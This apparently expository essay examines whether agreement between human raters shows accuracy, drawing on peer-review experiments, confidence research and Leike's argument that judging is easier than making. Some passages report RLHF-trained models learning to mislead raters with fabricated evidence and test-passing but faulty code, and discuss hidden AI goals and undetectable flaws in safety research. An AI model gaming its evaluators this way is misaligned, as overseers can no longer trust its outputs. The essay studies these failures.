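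Misreading, confusing text, unclear fit to the question and ignorance of earlier work together account for 37% of the disagreements. All of these should be fairly easy to fix, so it is odd that discussion did not raise agreement with the other pair. One explanation is that correcting slips raises agreement only if careful readers tend to agree. If they agree about half the time, a correction is as likely to create a disagreement as to remove one. The result suggests that even researchers who had read both proposals properly agreed at close to chance on a typical pair.

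The list of causes also misses raters' inconsistency with themselves. Partners in a discussion give reasons for their scores, and they are unlikely to say that they would have scored the proposals differently on another day. Any disagreement caused by this inconsistency would have been attributed to one of the other causes. *TASTE* does not report how often raters gave the same scores again without a discussion in between, so the extent of the inconsistency is unknown.

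### How AI models did on TASTE

Claude Fable 5 did best of the 19 models tested, matching the labels on 60% of the 92 pairs. The other models ranged from 41% to 59%. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so even the best score is barely distinguishable from guessing. Fable 5 reached 60% only at its highest reasoning setting, and matched 48% at a low one. Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

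A model can score low on this test because it applies different standards from the raters, not only because its judgment is poor. Raters and models both received guidelines against focusing on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often judged by that anyway. Fable 5 matched 69% of the labels when the two proposals answered different questions, but only 31% when they answered the same one. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models by an average of 17 points on pairs that shared a question, though there were only 18 such pairs.

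The human raters also had an advantage over the models. The 77% comes from raters who had already discussed the proposals with a colleague, whereas the models judged without any discussion. *TASTE* does not report how often a researcher working alone would match the labels on the 92 selected pairs.

Research judgment can be tested without agreement between raters if the research has a measurable result. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), AI models designed a series of experiments on eight problems in AI development, and a separate coding agent ran them. The score depended on how much computing a model needed to match a human expert's result. Claude Opus 5.5 did best and was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). *TasteVal* covers the design of experiments on a given problem, while *TASTE* covers the choice of which project to pursue, so a model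 could do well on one and badly on the other. Still, measured results can settle the differing expectations that caused 23% of the disagreements in *TASTE*, whereas discussion can only reveal them.

### What the remedies cost

Developers usually raise agreement by writing guidelines, which set a standard for raters to apply in place of their own preferences. If 60% of people prefer concise answers and 40% prefer detailed ones, two raters chosen at random will agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If the guidelines require raters to choose the concise answer, agreement can rise to 100% without anyone's taste changing. The labels then reflect the developer's decision, and a model trained on them will suit 40% of its users badly.

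A developer may want raters to follow a rule instead of their own judgment. A company that has decided its assistant should not give dangerous instructions has no reason to ask raters whether it should, and raters who ignore the rule are making errors. A rule is a problem when the developer writes it only to make the labels more consistent, or later presents the labels as evidence of what people prefer.

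Detailed guidelines don't guarantee agreement either. The raters for TASTE had long instructions that described every score and included a worked example, but their agreement still began at 53%. A description such as "research scholar level" helps only if the raters already have similar ideas of what a research scholar would propose.

Rubrics break a judgment into separate requirements, which brought near-perfect agreement in *MKA*. But disagreement about standards may have moved to the writing of the criteria, where nobody measures it. A developer could measure it by asking two teams to write rubrics independently for the same task and checking how often the rubrics produce the same winner.

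Discussion is a good way to expose misreadings and missing knowledge, and it leaves a record of why people differed. But raters can also conform to a confident or senior partner who wins the argument without being right, which raises agreement without improving the labels. Comparing revised judgments with those of people outside the discussion, as in *TASTE*, is a better check than comparing them with the group's own final average, as Cooper and colleagues did. Developers can also keep the original scores to see how far apart the raters were before they talked.

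Filtering raises agreement most reliably, because it removes the disagreements. When Dsouza and Kovatchev dropped the items on which raters were three or more points apart, weighted kappa rose from 0.48 to 0.70 for separate scores and from 0.43 to 0.72 for comparisons. They describe the filtered data as high in quality, but the share of cases in which a rater's choice matched the one implied by her own scores rose only from 60% to 62%. The filtered labels were therefore almost as sensitive to the format of the task as before.

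Filtering also exaggerates the majority's preference. Suppose again that 60% of raters prefer concise answers, and that a developer collects three votes per pair and keeps only the unanimous pairs. All three raters will choose the concise answer on 21.6% of pairs and the detailed one on 6.4%, so the concise answer wins 77% of the pairs that remain. A reward model fitted to these labels would give the concise answer a lead of 1.2 points, three times the 0.4 it would give if fitted to all the votes. Training a language model on those scores would push it much harder towards concise answers than its users' opinions warrant.

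Some developers try to model the differences between raters instead of removing them. Dsouza and Kovatchev cite a 2024 method by Poddar and colleagues in which the reward model infers what kind of user made each choice. The method outperformed existing approaches by 10% to 25%. Such a method needs several reasonably stable choices from each person. If raters often reverse their own verdicts, it could misclassify passing moods as differences in taste between groups of users.

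## Can raters agree and still be wrong?

Two raters who make the same mistake agree with each other. The estimate that raters who agree 73% of the time are about 84% accurate assumes that their mistakes are independent, which is often untrue. People with similar knowledge who read the same text under the same time pressure tend to make mistakes in the same places. These correlated errors raise the agreement rate while lowering accuracy.

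### Two raters fooled by the same items

Suppose two raters are each right 84% of the time and make independent mistakes. Then one item in five acquires a trap, such as an invented statistic, and both raters always fall for it. They now agree on every trap and on 73.1% of the other items:

agreement rate = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.731 = 0.785

label accuracy = 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.84 = 0.672

A developer who sees only the agreement rate and assumes the raters make mistakes independently would estimate their accuracy at 88%. The traps have raised that estimate by four points while lowering the raters' actual accuracy by 17 points.

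| Share of items that fool everyone | Agreement rate | Accuracy inferred from agreement | True accuracy of one rater | True accuracy of a majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 84% | 84% | 93% |
| 10% | 75.8% | 86% | 76% | 84% |
| 20% | 78.5% | 88% | 67% | 75% |
| 40% | 83.9% | 91% | 50% | 56% |

In the last row, the raters agree on 84% of items although their labels are no more accurate than coin flips. These results are consistent with the upper limit that an agreement rate sets on accuracy, since the true accuracies are all well below it. Extra raters help only with the ordinary items, so when a fifth of the items are traps, even a very large panel's majority vote is right at most 80% of the time.

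### Confidence follows the popular answer

In *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers* (2008), the psychologist Asher Koriat gave 41 students 105 general-knowledge questions with two possible answers each, and deliberately included misleading ones. The students chose an answer to each question and rated their confidence in it from 50% (a guess) to 100% (certainty). Koriat then sorted the questions by how the students had voted, and counted a clear majority only where at least 28 of the 41 chose the same answer.

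| Questions | Number | Correct answers | Average confidence | Correlation between confidence and correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most students right | 35 | 77.8% | 80.6% | 0.47 |
| No clear majority | 57 | 52.6% | 65.0% | 0.04 |
| Most students wrong | 13 | 22.9% | 69.2% | −0.24 |

The last column is the average of each student's rank correlation. On questions that most students got wrong, students were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. The more knowledgeable half showed the same pattern. Students also chose the popular answer faster and repeated it more reliably when they saw the questions again, so self-consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy either.

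Koriat did not report how often pairs of students agreed, but the vote counts imply a minimum. Two students must have agreed on at least about 64% of the questions in each of two groups, those that most students got right and those that most got wrong. Actual agreement was probably somewhat higher in the first group, where near-unanimous votes were more common. Still, a developer who saw 64% agreement could not tell whether the students were right 78% of the time or 23%.

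Koriat (2011) explains the pattern with a simple model. People with similar experience share a pool of considerations about a question. Each person recalls a few of them, picks the answer that most of them favour, and feels more certain the more consistently they favour it. If 75% of the pool favours one answer and each person recalls seven considerations, 93% of people will choose that answer. Two people will then agree 87% of the time, whether that answer is right or wrong.

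The same reversal occurs in perception, when people judge which of two irregular lines is longer or which of two shapes is larger. *When Reality Is Out of Focus* (Koriat, 2018) assembled 16 experiments on knowledge, perception, memory and predictions of other people's choices. In all of them, people were more confident when right on ordinary items and more confident when wrong on misleading ones. According to *Subjective Confidence in the Response to Personality Questions*, confidence predicts agreement with the majority better than it predicts correctness.

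Confidence is still useful on most everyday questions, because the popular answer is usually right. When Koriat drew pairs of European countries at random, people picked the one with the larger population 79.5% of the time and the one with the larger area 78.2% of the time. Confidence can mislead on material that differs from everyday experience, which may include answers from a model trained to win approval.

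Shared considerations also influence judgments more on some items than on others. *Inter-Item Differences in Metacognitive Judgments* (Koriat and Yehudai, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether they knew an answer that they could not recall. The correlation between the strength of a person's feeling and the share of others who made the same judgment averaged 0.22, but ranged from −0.41 to 0.90 across individual questions. These differences between questions were fairly stable across two halves of the group. The judgments were about memory, not other people's work, but the results suggest that no single correction for shared error would suit a whole dataset.

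### Filtering by confidence or consensus

Developers often keep the labels that raters were most confident in, or the ones that several raters agreed on. *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (Koriat, 2012) tested a simple version of the confidence filter by pairing participants who had never communicated and keeping the more confident answer. On lines and shapes that most people judged correctly, this raised accuracy from 82.5% for the better member of each pair to 85.9%. On items that most people got wrong, it lowered accuracy from 26.6% to 19.9%, while keeping the less confident answer would have given 31.9%. At these rates, the filter raises overall accuracy as long as fewer than about a third of the items mislead most people.

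Consensus filters have a similar weakness. In the example with traps in a fifth of the items, keeping only the items on which two raters agree raises label accuracy from 67% to 72%. A developer who assumed independent mistakes would expect 98%. Stricter filters make the labels worse. Accuracy falls to 70% if three raters must agree and to 63% if five must agree, which is lower than with no filter. The filter keeps every trap because all the raters give the same wrong answer, but it removes more ordinary items as more raters are required to agree, since a single mistake can break the agreement. Traps are 20% of the original items but 37% of those on which five raters agree.

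Filtering by consensus is a poor way to select training data because it mainly removes random slips, which a reward model can average out, and leaves the repeated mistakes that the model learns. It can also discard items where only one rater noticed a trap. The confidence filter in TASTE raised agreement between safety researchers, but there were no correct answers to compare against, so its effect on accuracy is unknown.

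### The "surprisingly popular" answer

When most of a crowd is wrong, the minority who know the right answer often know they are outnumbered. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) use this in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* to recover the right answer. Each person answers the question and predicts how many others will give each answer. The method selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

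One of their questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people said yes, presumably because it is a large and historic city, and they expected nearly everyone to agree. People who said no, many of whom probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg, expected others to say yes. Fewer people said yes than predicted, so the method correctly chose "no".

Prelec and colleagues also proved that votes and confidence alone cannot always identify the right answer, even if everyone reasons perfectly. They compared simplified versions of the Philadelphia question and a similar one about Columbia, which really is the capital of South Carolina. The average predictions below follow from the probabilities in their model.

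| | Is Philadelphia the capital? | Is Columbia the capital? |
|---|---|---|
| Share who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the share who say yes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

The first three rows are the same for both questions, so any rule that uses only votes and confidence must give both the same answer and get one wrong. A rule that also uses the predictions can distinguish the two questions.

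Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items, and it made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. On the items where they had also measured confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence. Compared with majority voting, it reduced errors by 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge. On most of the general-knowledge questions, people predicted a nearly even split, which gave the method few chances to overturn the majority.

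A test with artworks shows how voting can magnify a shared mistake. Art professionals judged whether each work's market price was above $30,000. For a work priced at $100,000, the average professional was right about 30% of the time, but the majority vote was right only about 10% of the time. Most professionals assumed that expensive works are rare, and the vote counted that assumption again for each of them. The surprisingly popular method corrected for this by calling a work expensive when at least about a quarter of the panel did.

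The method has limits that matter for preference data. It finds the answer that the raters' evidence best supports, even if that evidence is misleading. If every rater is fooled, the wrong answer gets 100% of the votes, which is more than they predicted, so the method selects it. It also needs several raters and an extra question for every item, whereas many preference comparisons have only one rater. Raters who want a particular answer to win can give dishonestly low predictions for it, although Prelec and colleagues describe a payment scheme that rewards honesty.

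### Assertive answers and missed factual errors

Language models can write a false statement as confidently as a true one. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether tone affects how many errors raters find. They had several models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious. Crowdworkers, who were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, then marked the errors in 1,500 responses. The researchers checked 300 of these themselves and treated their own verdicts as an estimate of the truth. The figures below exclude responses in which the model refused to answer.

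| Hidden instruction | Share in which crowdworkers found a factual error | Share in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported errors about half as often as the researchers in cautious responses, but less than a tenth as often in authoritative ones (2.2% versus 24.6%). The researchers' figures are rough, because they rest on about 60 responses per style and the researchers knew what they were testing. But sampling error is unlikely to explain the large gap in authoritative responses.

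Carelessness is not an obvious explanation either. In an earlier experiment with 900 responses, Hosking and colleagues mixed in responses to a different request, and crowdworkers rated them lower over 97% of the time. The crowdworkers also marked these responses as less factual, although a response to the wrong request can still be true. The researchers suspect that raters form a general impression early and let it influence their other judgments. If an assertive tone gives most raters the same good impression, their mistakes will be correlated.

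Hosking and colleagues measured agreement only in the earlier experiment, using Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected statistic related to the one Meta used for *Llama 2*. Scores ranged from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals, which they called good. But AC1 can be high just because one answer is much more common than the other. Raters who each marked a random 16% or so of responses as containing factual errors would also get 0.64, so that score doesn't show that the raters were finding the same errors.

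The bias can also affect preference labels. Crowdworkers' ratings of overall quality had a 0.68 correlation with assertiveness, and factual errors lowered the ratings much less than refusals did. The correlation doesn't prove that tone caused the higher ratings, since good responses may also sound more assertive. Either way, a reward model trained on such ratings could learn to reward an assertive tone.

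### Raters' errors after training on human approval

Training gives a model many chances to learn what raters miss. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured raters' accuracy before and after RLHF on two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters experienced in reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge each argument. In the second, the model wrote a short program. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run tests on it.

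For the questions, the researchers trained two models. One used a reward model built from people's verdicts on the same kind of argument, and the other used a reward model built from general chatbot preferences. The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to build a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, since raters also relied mostly on simple tests.

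| Task and training signal | Raters' wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters approved of the trained models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the outputs were hardly more correct. The trained question-answering models fabricated more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the raters' own tests. One such program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the rater's first test.

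Raters tried just as hard with the trained model, using the full three minutes on the questions in both conditions and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When the researchers instead rewarded a model for being correct, raters' acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less, which suggests that the flawed reward caused most of the increase. Hosking and colleagues had hoped that trained and well-motivated raters would reduce such problems. Wen and colleagues screened and trained their raters and paid them more for correct verdicts, but the raters' error rates still rose.

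Parts of the design made mistakes more likely. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far too long to read in three minutes, and raters with more time would probably have caught more errors. The raters also judged one output at a time, whereas for preference data they would compare two.

Wen and colleagues measured accuracy for both the questions and the programs, but reported agreement, as a correlation, only for the programs. Raters' verdicts correlated with one another at 0.63 but with the correct answer at only 0.49. If their mistakes had been independent, their verdicts would have correlated with one another at 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. Raters must therefore have made many of the same mistakes, probably because they used similar tests. In a pilot, they had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and such tests would all miss bugs that appear only on complicated input. A developer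 who saw only the 0.63 and assumed independent mistakes would estimate the correlation with the correct answer at √0.63, or 0.79, instead of 0.49.

The paper does not report whether agreement rose or fell after training. Agreement can stay the same even when accuracy falls below chance. If their mistakes are independent, raters who are wrong 58.5% of the time, as in the first row of the table, agree 51% of the time, the same rate as raters who are right 58.5% of the time.

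The error rates in both studies are out of date. Wen and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters, and Hosking and colleagues used models from 2023. Current models make fewer elementary mistakes, but their remaining mistakes may be harder to see, so raters' error rates today could be higher or lower. Raters can still share blind spots, whichever model they are judging.

### Checks that can show accuracy

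High agreement does not guarantee high accuracy, although low agreement rules it out. To measure raters' accuracy, a developer has to compare their labels with something other than more opinions of the same kind.

The most direct check is to mix in items with known answers, such as programs with a full set of tests or questions about a text with a settled answer. In the example with traps, raters are 67% accurate, but their agreement suggests 88%. Testing them on 50 items with known answers would give an estimate with a margin of error of about 13 points, enough to rule out 88%. The same items can reveal shared mistakes. In that example, when one rater is wrong, the other is wrong 67% of the time, compared with 33% if their mistakes were independent.

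Known-answer items need to be as hard as the real ones. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers nearly always spotted a response to the wrong request, but this was little evidence that they could spot a false claim in a relevant response. If experts supply the known answers after reading the same persuasive text as the raters, it may mislead them too.

When there is no answer key, a developer can test raters by changing a figure or removing a necessary step in a sound response and counting how many raters notice. *Play Favorites* used deliberately damaged answers in this way. But planted errors may be easier to find than those that arise in training. Wen and colleagues tested a method for detecting flawed programs from a model's internal activity. Other researchers had found it almost perfect on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code. It did little better than guessing on the model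 that had learned to mislead raters without being deliberately trained to do so.

A developer can use later outcomes to check judgments that nobody can verify at the time, such as a forecast, a diagnosis or a choice between research projects. These outcomes are slow to arrive and often show only what happened with the chosen option. If a patient has surgery, nobody can observe how she would have fared without it. For matters of taste, a developer can check only the factual parts of a judgment.

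## Does low agreement show that judging is no easier than making?

Low agreement shows that people find a piece of work hard to judge. An agreement rate doesn't measure how long the work took or how often people succeed at it, so it can't show that they would find the work equally hard to make. Even so, one of the best-known arguments that judging is easier than making relies partly on how often reviewers of machine-learning papers agree.

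### Leike's argument from peer review

In 2022 Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, wanted AI systems to do much of the research on making AI safe while people checked the results. The plan saves labour only if checking research is easier than doing it. Leike (2022) argues in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that evaluation is easier than generation in most fields. Football crowds can tell who is winning, though few spectators could play at that level. Shoppers compare smartphones they couldn't build, and companies assess employees in a small fraction of the time the employees spend working. Most computer scientists believe that many formal problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find.

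Leike's example from research is NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and that four reviewers spend about three hours each on it. When two committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject, and on 94% for the top-rated papers. Considering that writing took about 80 times as long as reviewing, Leike calls this "incredibly high" and much higher than the 70–80% agreement between OpenAI's own raters. He adds that agreement at chance level would have counted against his plan.

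The 77% is inside the 70–80% range, so only the 94% is higher than the raters' agreement. Neither figure allows for chance.

### Two committees, one set of papers

NeurIPS has tested the consistency of its reviewing twice. In 2014, Cortes and Lawrence, who chaired the conference, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees, and 166 papers completed both reviews (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with 882 papers, and the committees did not know about it (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, 2021).

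The last column covers the few papers that a committee chose for a talk or a "spotlight". The chance figures and kappas are calculated from the published counts.

| | Accepted, 2014 | Accepted, 2021 | Chosen for a talk or spotlight, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both committees chose the paper | 22 | 99 | 3 |
| Only one chose it | 43 | 203 | 48 |
| Neither chose it | 101 | 580 | 831 |
| Agreement rate | 74.1% | 77.0% | 94.6% |
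| Expected by chance | 61.3% | 64.9% | 94.1% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.330 | 0.345 | 0.083 |
| Share of one committee's choices that the other did not make | 49% | 51% | 89% |

Leike's 77% is accurate, but the committees rejected more than three-quarters of the papers, so they would have agreed on 65% by picking at random. Their kappa was 0.345, below the 0.40 to 0.60 that corresponds to 70–80% agreement on a choice between two answers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), a later report on the same experiment, concludes that about half of the accepted papers would be different if the conference repeated its review.

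The 94% appears to come from the last column, and it is hardly evidence of agreement. One committee picked 29 papers for a talk or spotlight and the other picked 25, with three in common. They agreed on nearly 95% of papers because both passed over almost all of them. Picking at random would have produced 94% agreement. More than half of the spotlights that either committee recommended would have been rejected from the conference by the other.

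The committees' scores allow a fairer comparison with OpenAI's raters. In 2014 the two committees' average scores for the same paper correlated at 0.55. By the conversion used earlier for faces and employees, they would agree about 69% of the time on which of two random submissions was better. The 2021 decisions imply almost the same correlation, about 0.56, if opinions of papers follow a bell curve. The committees agreed less than OpenAI's raters did, even though each committee's score combines several reviewers and OpenAI's rates compare individuals. But the committees were judging much more difficult work.

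Some of the disagreement was harmless. In 2021, leaving out decisions that a committee had marked as close calls reduced the share of conflicting decisions from 23% to 16%. The organisers later showed committee members the other committee's reviews and asked why the decisions differed. In 48% of the answers, members said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. But some disagreements did more damage than a close call, because one committee's checking had missed an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other had found.

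The experiment may also have exaggerated the disagreement because, for 50 papers, authors replied only to the committee that had given the higher scores.

### Reviewers one at a time

Individual reviewers agree less than committees do. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average kappa between reviewers was 0.17, and the average intraclass correlation for a single reviewer was 0.34. The 0.34 may be slightly too low, because the method averaged some ordinary correlations with the square roots of intraclass correlations and then squared the result. But larger studies found less agreement, and an analysis that gives them more weight puts the figure at 0.23.

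Reviews of grant applications show a similar level of agreement. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 89,284 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The intraclass correlation was 0.18 to 0.29 for a single reviewer and 0.50 to 0.65 for the averaged scores that the funders used. Extra effort helped little, as reviewers with more responsibility for an application disagreed only about 6% less. Outside experts chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed about 15% more than other reviewers, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

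NeurIPS reviewers seem to be in the same range, although Cortes and Lawrence's estimate is higher. They calculated that half of the variance in reviewers' scores, after adjusting for each reviewer's generosity, reflects quality that all reviewers recognise. If a single reviewer's reliability were 0.50, the average scores of two separate groups of three reviewers should correlate at 0.75. The observed correlation was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.065, which implies a reliability of about 0.29 for a single reviewer. A likely reason for the difference is that reviewers on the same committee discuss the paper, which makes their scores more alike than independent reviewers' scores would be.

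Low reliability can also result from the choice of proposals. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* notes that several studies with low reliability had included only the strongest proposals, such as the top 18%, and that reliability was higher across the full range. This cannot explain the NeurIPS results, because the organisers drew their papers at random from all submissions.

Reviewers also agree least on some of the questions that matter most. In *Structured peer review*, a pilot at 23 Elsevier journals, reviewers answered set questions about 107 manuscripts. They agreed at least partly about flow and structure for 72% of manuscripts, about whether the data supported the conclusions for 53%, and about whether the statistics were sound and fully described for 52%. A reader can assess structure in one reading, but has to work through the analysis to assess the statistics.

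### How much disagreement would make reviewing as costly as writing?

Part of Leike's argument still holds after these corrections. In 2021, a paper that one committee accepted had a 49% chance of acceptance by the other, compared with 15% for a paper that the first committee rejected. A committee therefore detects something that other reviewers would recognise, and does so in about an eightieth of the time the paper took to write.

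Because reviewing takes so little time, a conference could also reduce the noise by using more reviewers. If the scores of two committees correlate at 0.55, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the average of eight committees a reliability of at least 0.90. By Leike's estimate, that takes 96 hours, less than a tenth of the writing time. Reaching the same reliability would take as long as the writing only if the correlation between committees were about 0.10. Two committees would then agree on 53% of random pairs, the rate TASTE's safety researchers started at.

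Agreement has to be extremely low before the time spent on extra reviewers cancels out a large difference in hours between making and judging. But adding reviewers does not correct mistakes they share.

Cortes and Lawrence tested the validity of reviewers' scores by counting citations seven years later. Among 414 accepted papers, the scores had no significant correlation with citations (0.05, with a standard error of 0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. They conclude that reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than at picking out the best. Part of the difference may be statistical, since accepted papers all have similar scores. Citations are also a poor measure of whether a result is correct. Still, one rejected paper received more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

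Leike's claim that judging is easier than making is easiest to defend for what he calls "the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS". The committee's verdict defines success at that task, so the committee cannot be wrong about it. But testing whether reviewers can recognise good research requires a measure of quality other than their own decisions.

More time with a paper may not produce agreement about its quality either. NeurIPS's *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions* documents disagreements over quality between co-authors as well as between authors and reviewers. About half of the authors said that reading the reviews had changed their view of their own paper. So reviewers probably don't disagree only because they spend just a few hours on a paper.

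### Cost, accuracy and signal per hour

"Judging is easier than making" can mean three things, each of which needs different evidence.

Judging can be easier than making in the sense that it takes less time. Peer review strongly supports this, as does GDPval, where grading took about an hour and the work about seven. Comparing hours is only meaningful if the judgments are useful, since grading at random would take even less time.

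The claim that judging is easier than making can mean that people recognise good work more often than they produce it. Agreement between judges limits how accurate they can be, but it doesn't measure how well people make things. The raw percentages are also hard to compare, because guessing answers a yes-or-no question correctly half the time but almost never produces a correct proof. Someone who writes 10% of proofs correctly and judges 55% of them correctly may therefore be better at writing proofs than at judging them.

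Saying that judging is easier than making can also mean that an hour of judging improves a model more than an hour of making. This meaning matters most for AI training, and neither agreement nor accuracy is enough to settle whether the claim is true. A preference label carries less than one bit of information about which answer is better, while a written demonstration carries hundreds of bits, though most of them concern wording. A fair test would be to spend equal hours on judging and making, then compare the resulting models.

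The value of a judge's accuracy depends on how often makers succeed. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that anyone who can check solutions can also produce them, by going through candidates until one passes. The difference in difficulty between judging and making is then the effort the search takes. When the judge can only estimate quality, the search improves the average result but doesn't guarantee that any single result is good.

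Suppose a judge is right about good and bad work with the same probability p. Approval then multiplies the odds that a piece is good:

odds after approval = odds before × p / (1 − p)

The table uses an accuracy of 84%, the estimate for preference raters who agree 73% of the time and make independent mistakes.

| Share of attempts that are good | Share good after one judge approves | Share good after three independent judges approve |
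|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 99% |
| 10% | 37% | 94% |
| 1% | 5% | 59% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 13% |

The same judge is a reliable guide when half of the attempts are good but almost useless when only one in a thousand is. Adding judges helps, but it also means making more attempts. When 1% of attempts are good, a developer needs about 170 attempts for each good one that three judges approve.

Shared mistakes limit this kind of search. If 1% of attempts are good and 5% of the bad ones fool every judge, adding judges can't raise the share of good attempts among those approved above 17%.

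### Problems that are easier to solve than to check

For some problems, making is easier than judging. It is easy to write a computer program that stops, such as one that prints a word and ends, but no general procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop. The formal problems in Leike's argument behave differently, partly because of how computer scientists chose them. The class NP consists, roughly, of problems whose solutions are quick to check. If some of those solutions are hard to find, checking is easier than solving for those problems, but this is not evidence about problems outside NP.

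One reply is that a customer can ask for a program that obviously stops and send back anything she cannot follow, so she doesn't have to judge every possible program. This works well when makers can present good work in a form that is easy to check, as mathematicians do with proofs, but less well when an honest maker's solution is too complex to simplify or when the maker is trying to hide something.

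The difficulty of judging also depends on the question. Someone shown a security hole in a program can usually confirm it quickly, but confirming that the program has no holes may take longer than writing it again. Peer review looks easy partly because journals do not expect reviewers to catch every error, but authors spend far longer on a paper and still make errors. Reviewing can be difficult, and reviewers can miss a great deal, but writing a better paper is harder still.

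Leike himself lists exceptions. It is easier to sign your name than to tell whether a scribble is your signature, and easier to encrypt a picture of a dog than to recognise the encrypted file as one. He also accepts that work designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate. If a reviewer cannot risk running a program because they suspect it contains hidden malicious code, writing a new one could be easier than finding the flaw. His everyday example is nutritional supplements, because buyers cannot test the contents without a laboratory and poor products are widespread.

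Leike's main remedy, in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), is to give the judge an AI assistant. He explains that a person who could never find a bug in a large program can often confirm one that an assistant points out. In an OpenAI experiment he cites, people found 50% more flaws in summaries when they had criticism written by a language model, even though he describes the task as easy for humans. The remedy depends on the assistant finding the important flaws. Leike acknowledges that knowing when to trust the assistant is an open problem, because it may be doing work that people cannot evaluate directly.

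### Research on AI safety

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, dispute the application Leike cares about most. They argue that AI systems could produce convincing but badly wrong safety research even if none of them tries to sabotage it.

The argument starts from tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. A central example is deciding whether a new AI system is secretly pursuing its own goals. Researchers cannot put the system in charge of something dangerous to see what happens, so they test it in artificial situations and must judge how much the results mean. If developers train AI systems to do research by rewarding reviewers' approval, the training removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose such mistakes.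 Physicists believed in the ether, a supposed medium for light waves, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon it. In AI safety, the first sign of a mistake could be the release of a dangerous system.

Bowkis and colleagues also worry about how researchers combine evidence. In their example, ten papers each suggest that a system is safe, but all rely on the same unstated assumption. Suppose a reader starts at even odds, and each paper doubles the odds that the system is safe. If the papers are independent, the risk that the system is unsafe falls to about 0.1%. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the shared assumption is wrong, in which case the papers provide no evidence, the risk is about 5%.

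An agreement rate cannot settle either worry. Reviewers may agree because they share a mistaken assumption, or disagree for reasons unrelated to it.

Leike anticipates part of this in his essay. He expects any measure of research quality to fail if developers optimise for it too hard, but thinks an imperfect measure can be useful for a while. He also argues that if safety research is no easier to evaluate than to produce, human researchers will struggle too, because someone who solved the problem could not convince anyone else, and every developer would have to solve it again. Bowkis and colleagues agree that human research contains undetected errors, but they expect errors in AI research to be harder to find, because AI systems make unfamiliar mistakes, share training data and produce far more work than people can read.

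The available results fit both positions. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. But benchmarks or automated audits could measure all ten, so nobody had to judge the research by overall impression. According to the paper, the result may not extend to open-ended work that is hard to supervise.

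Both sides could accept that checking safety research is easier than doing it, but they disagree about whether reviewers are accurate enough. In terms of the formula for approved work, Bowkis and colleagues worry about bad research that fools every judge, and about training that makes such research a growing share of what AI systems produce. Wen and colleagues showed that raters can be misled in this way on questions and short programs, but the size of the effect in safety research is unknown.

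### Solving and checking the same problems

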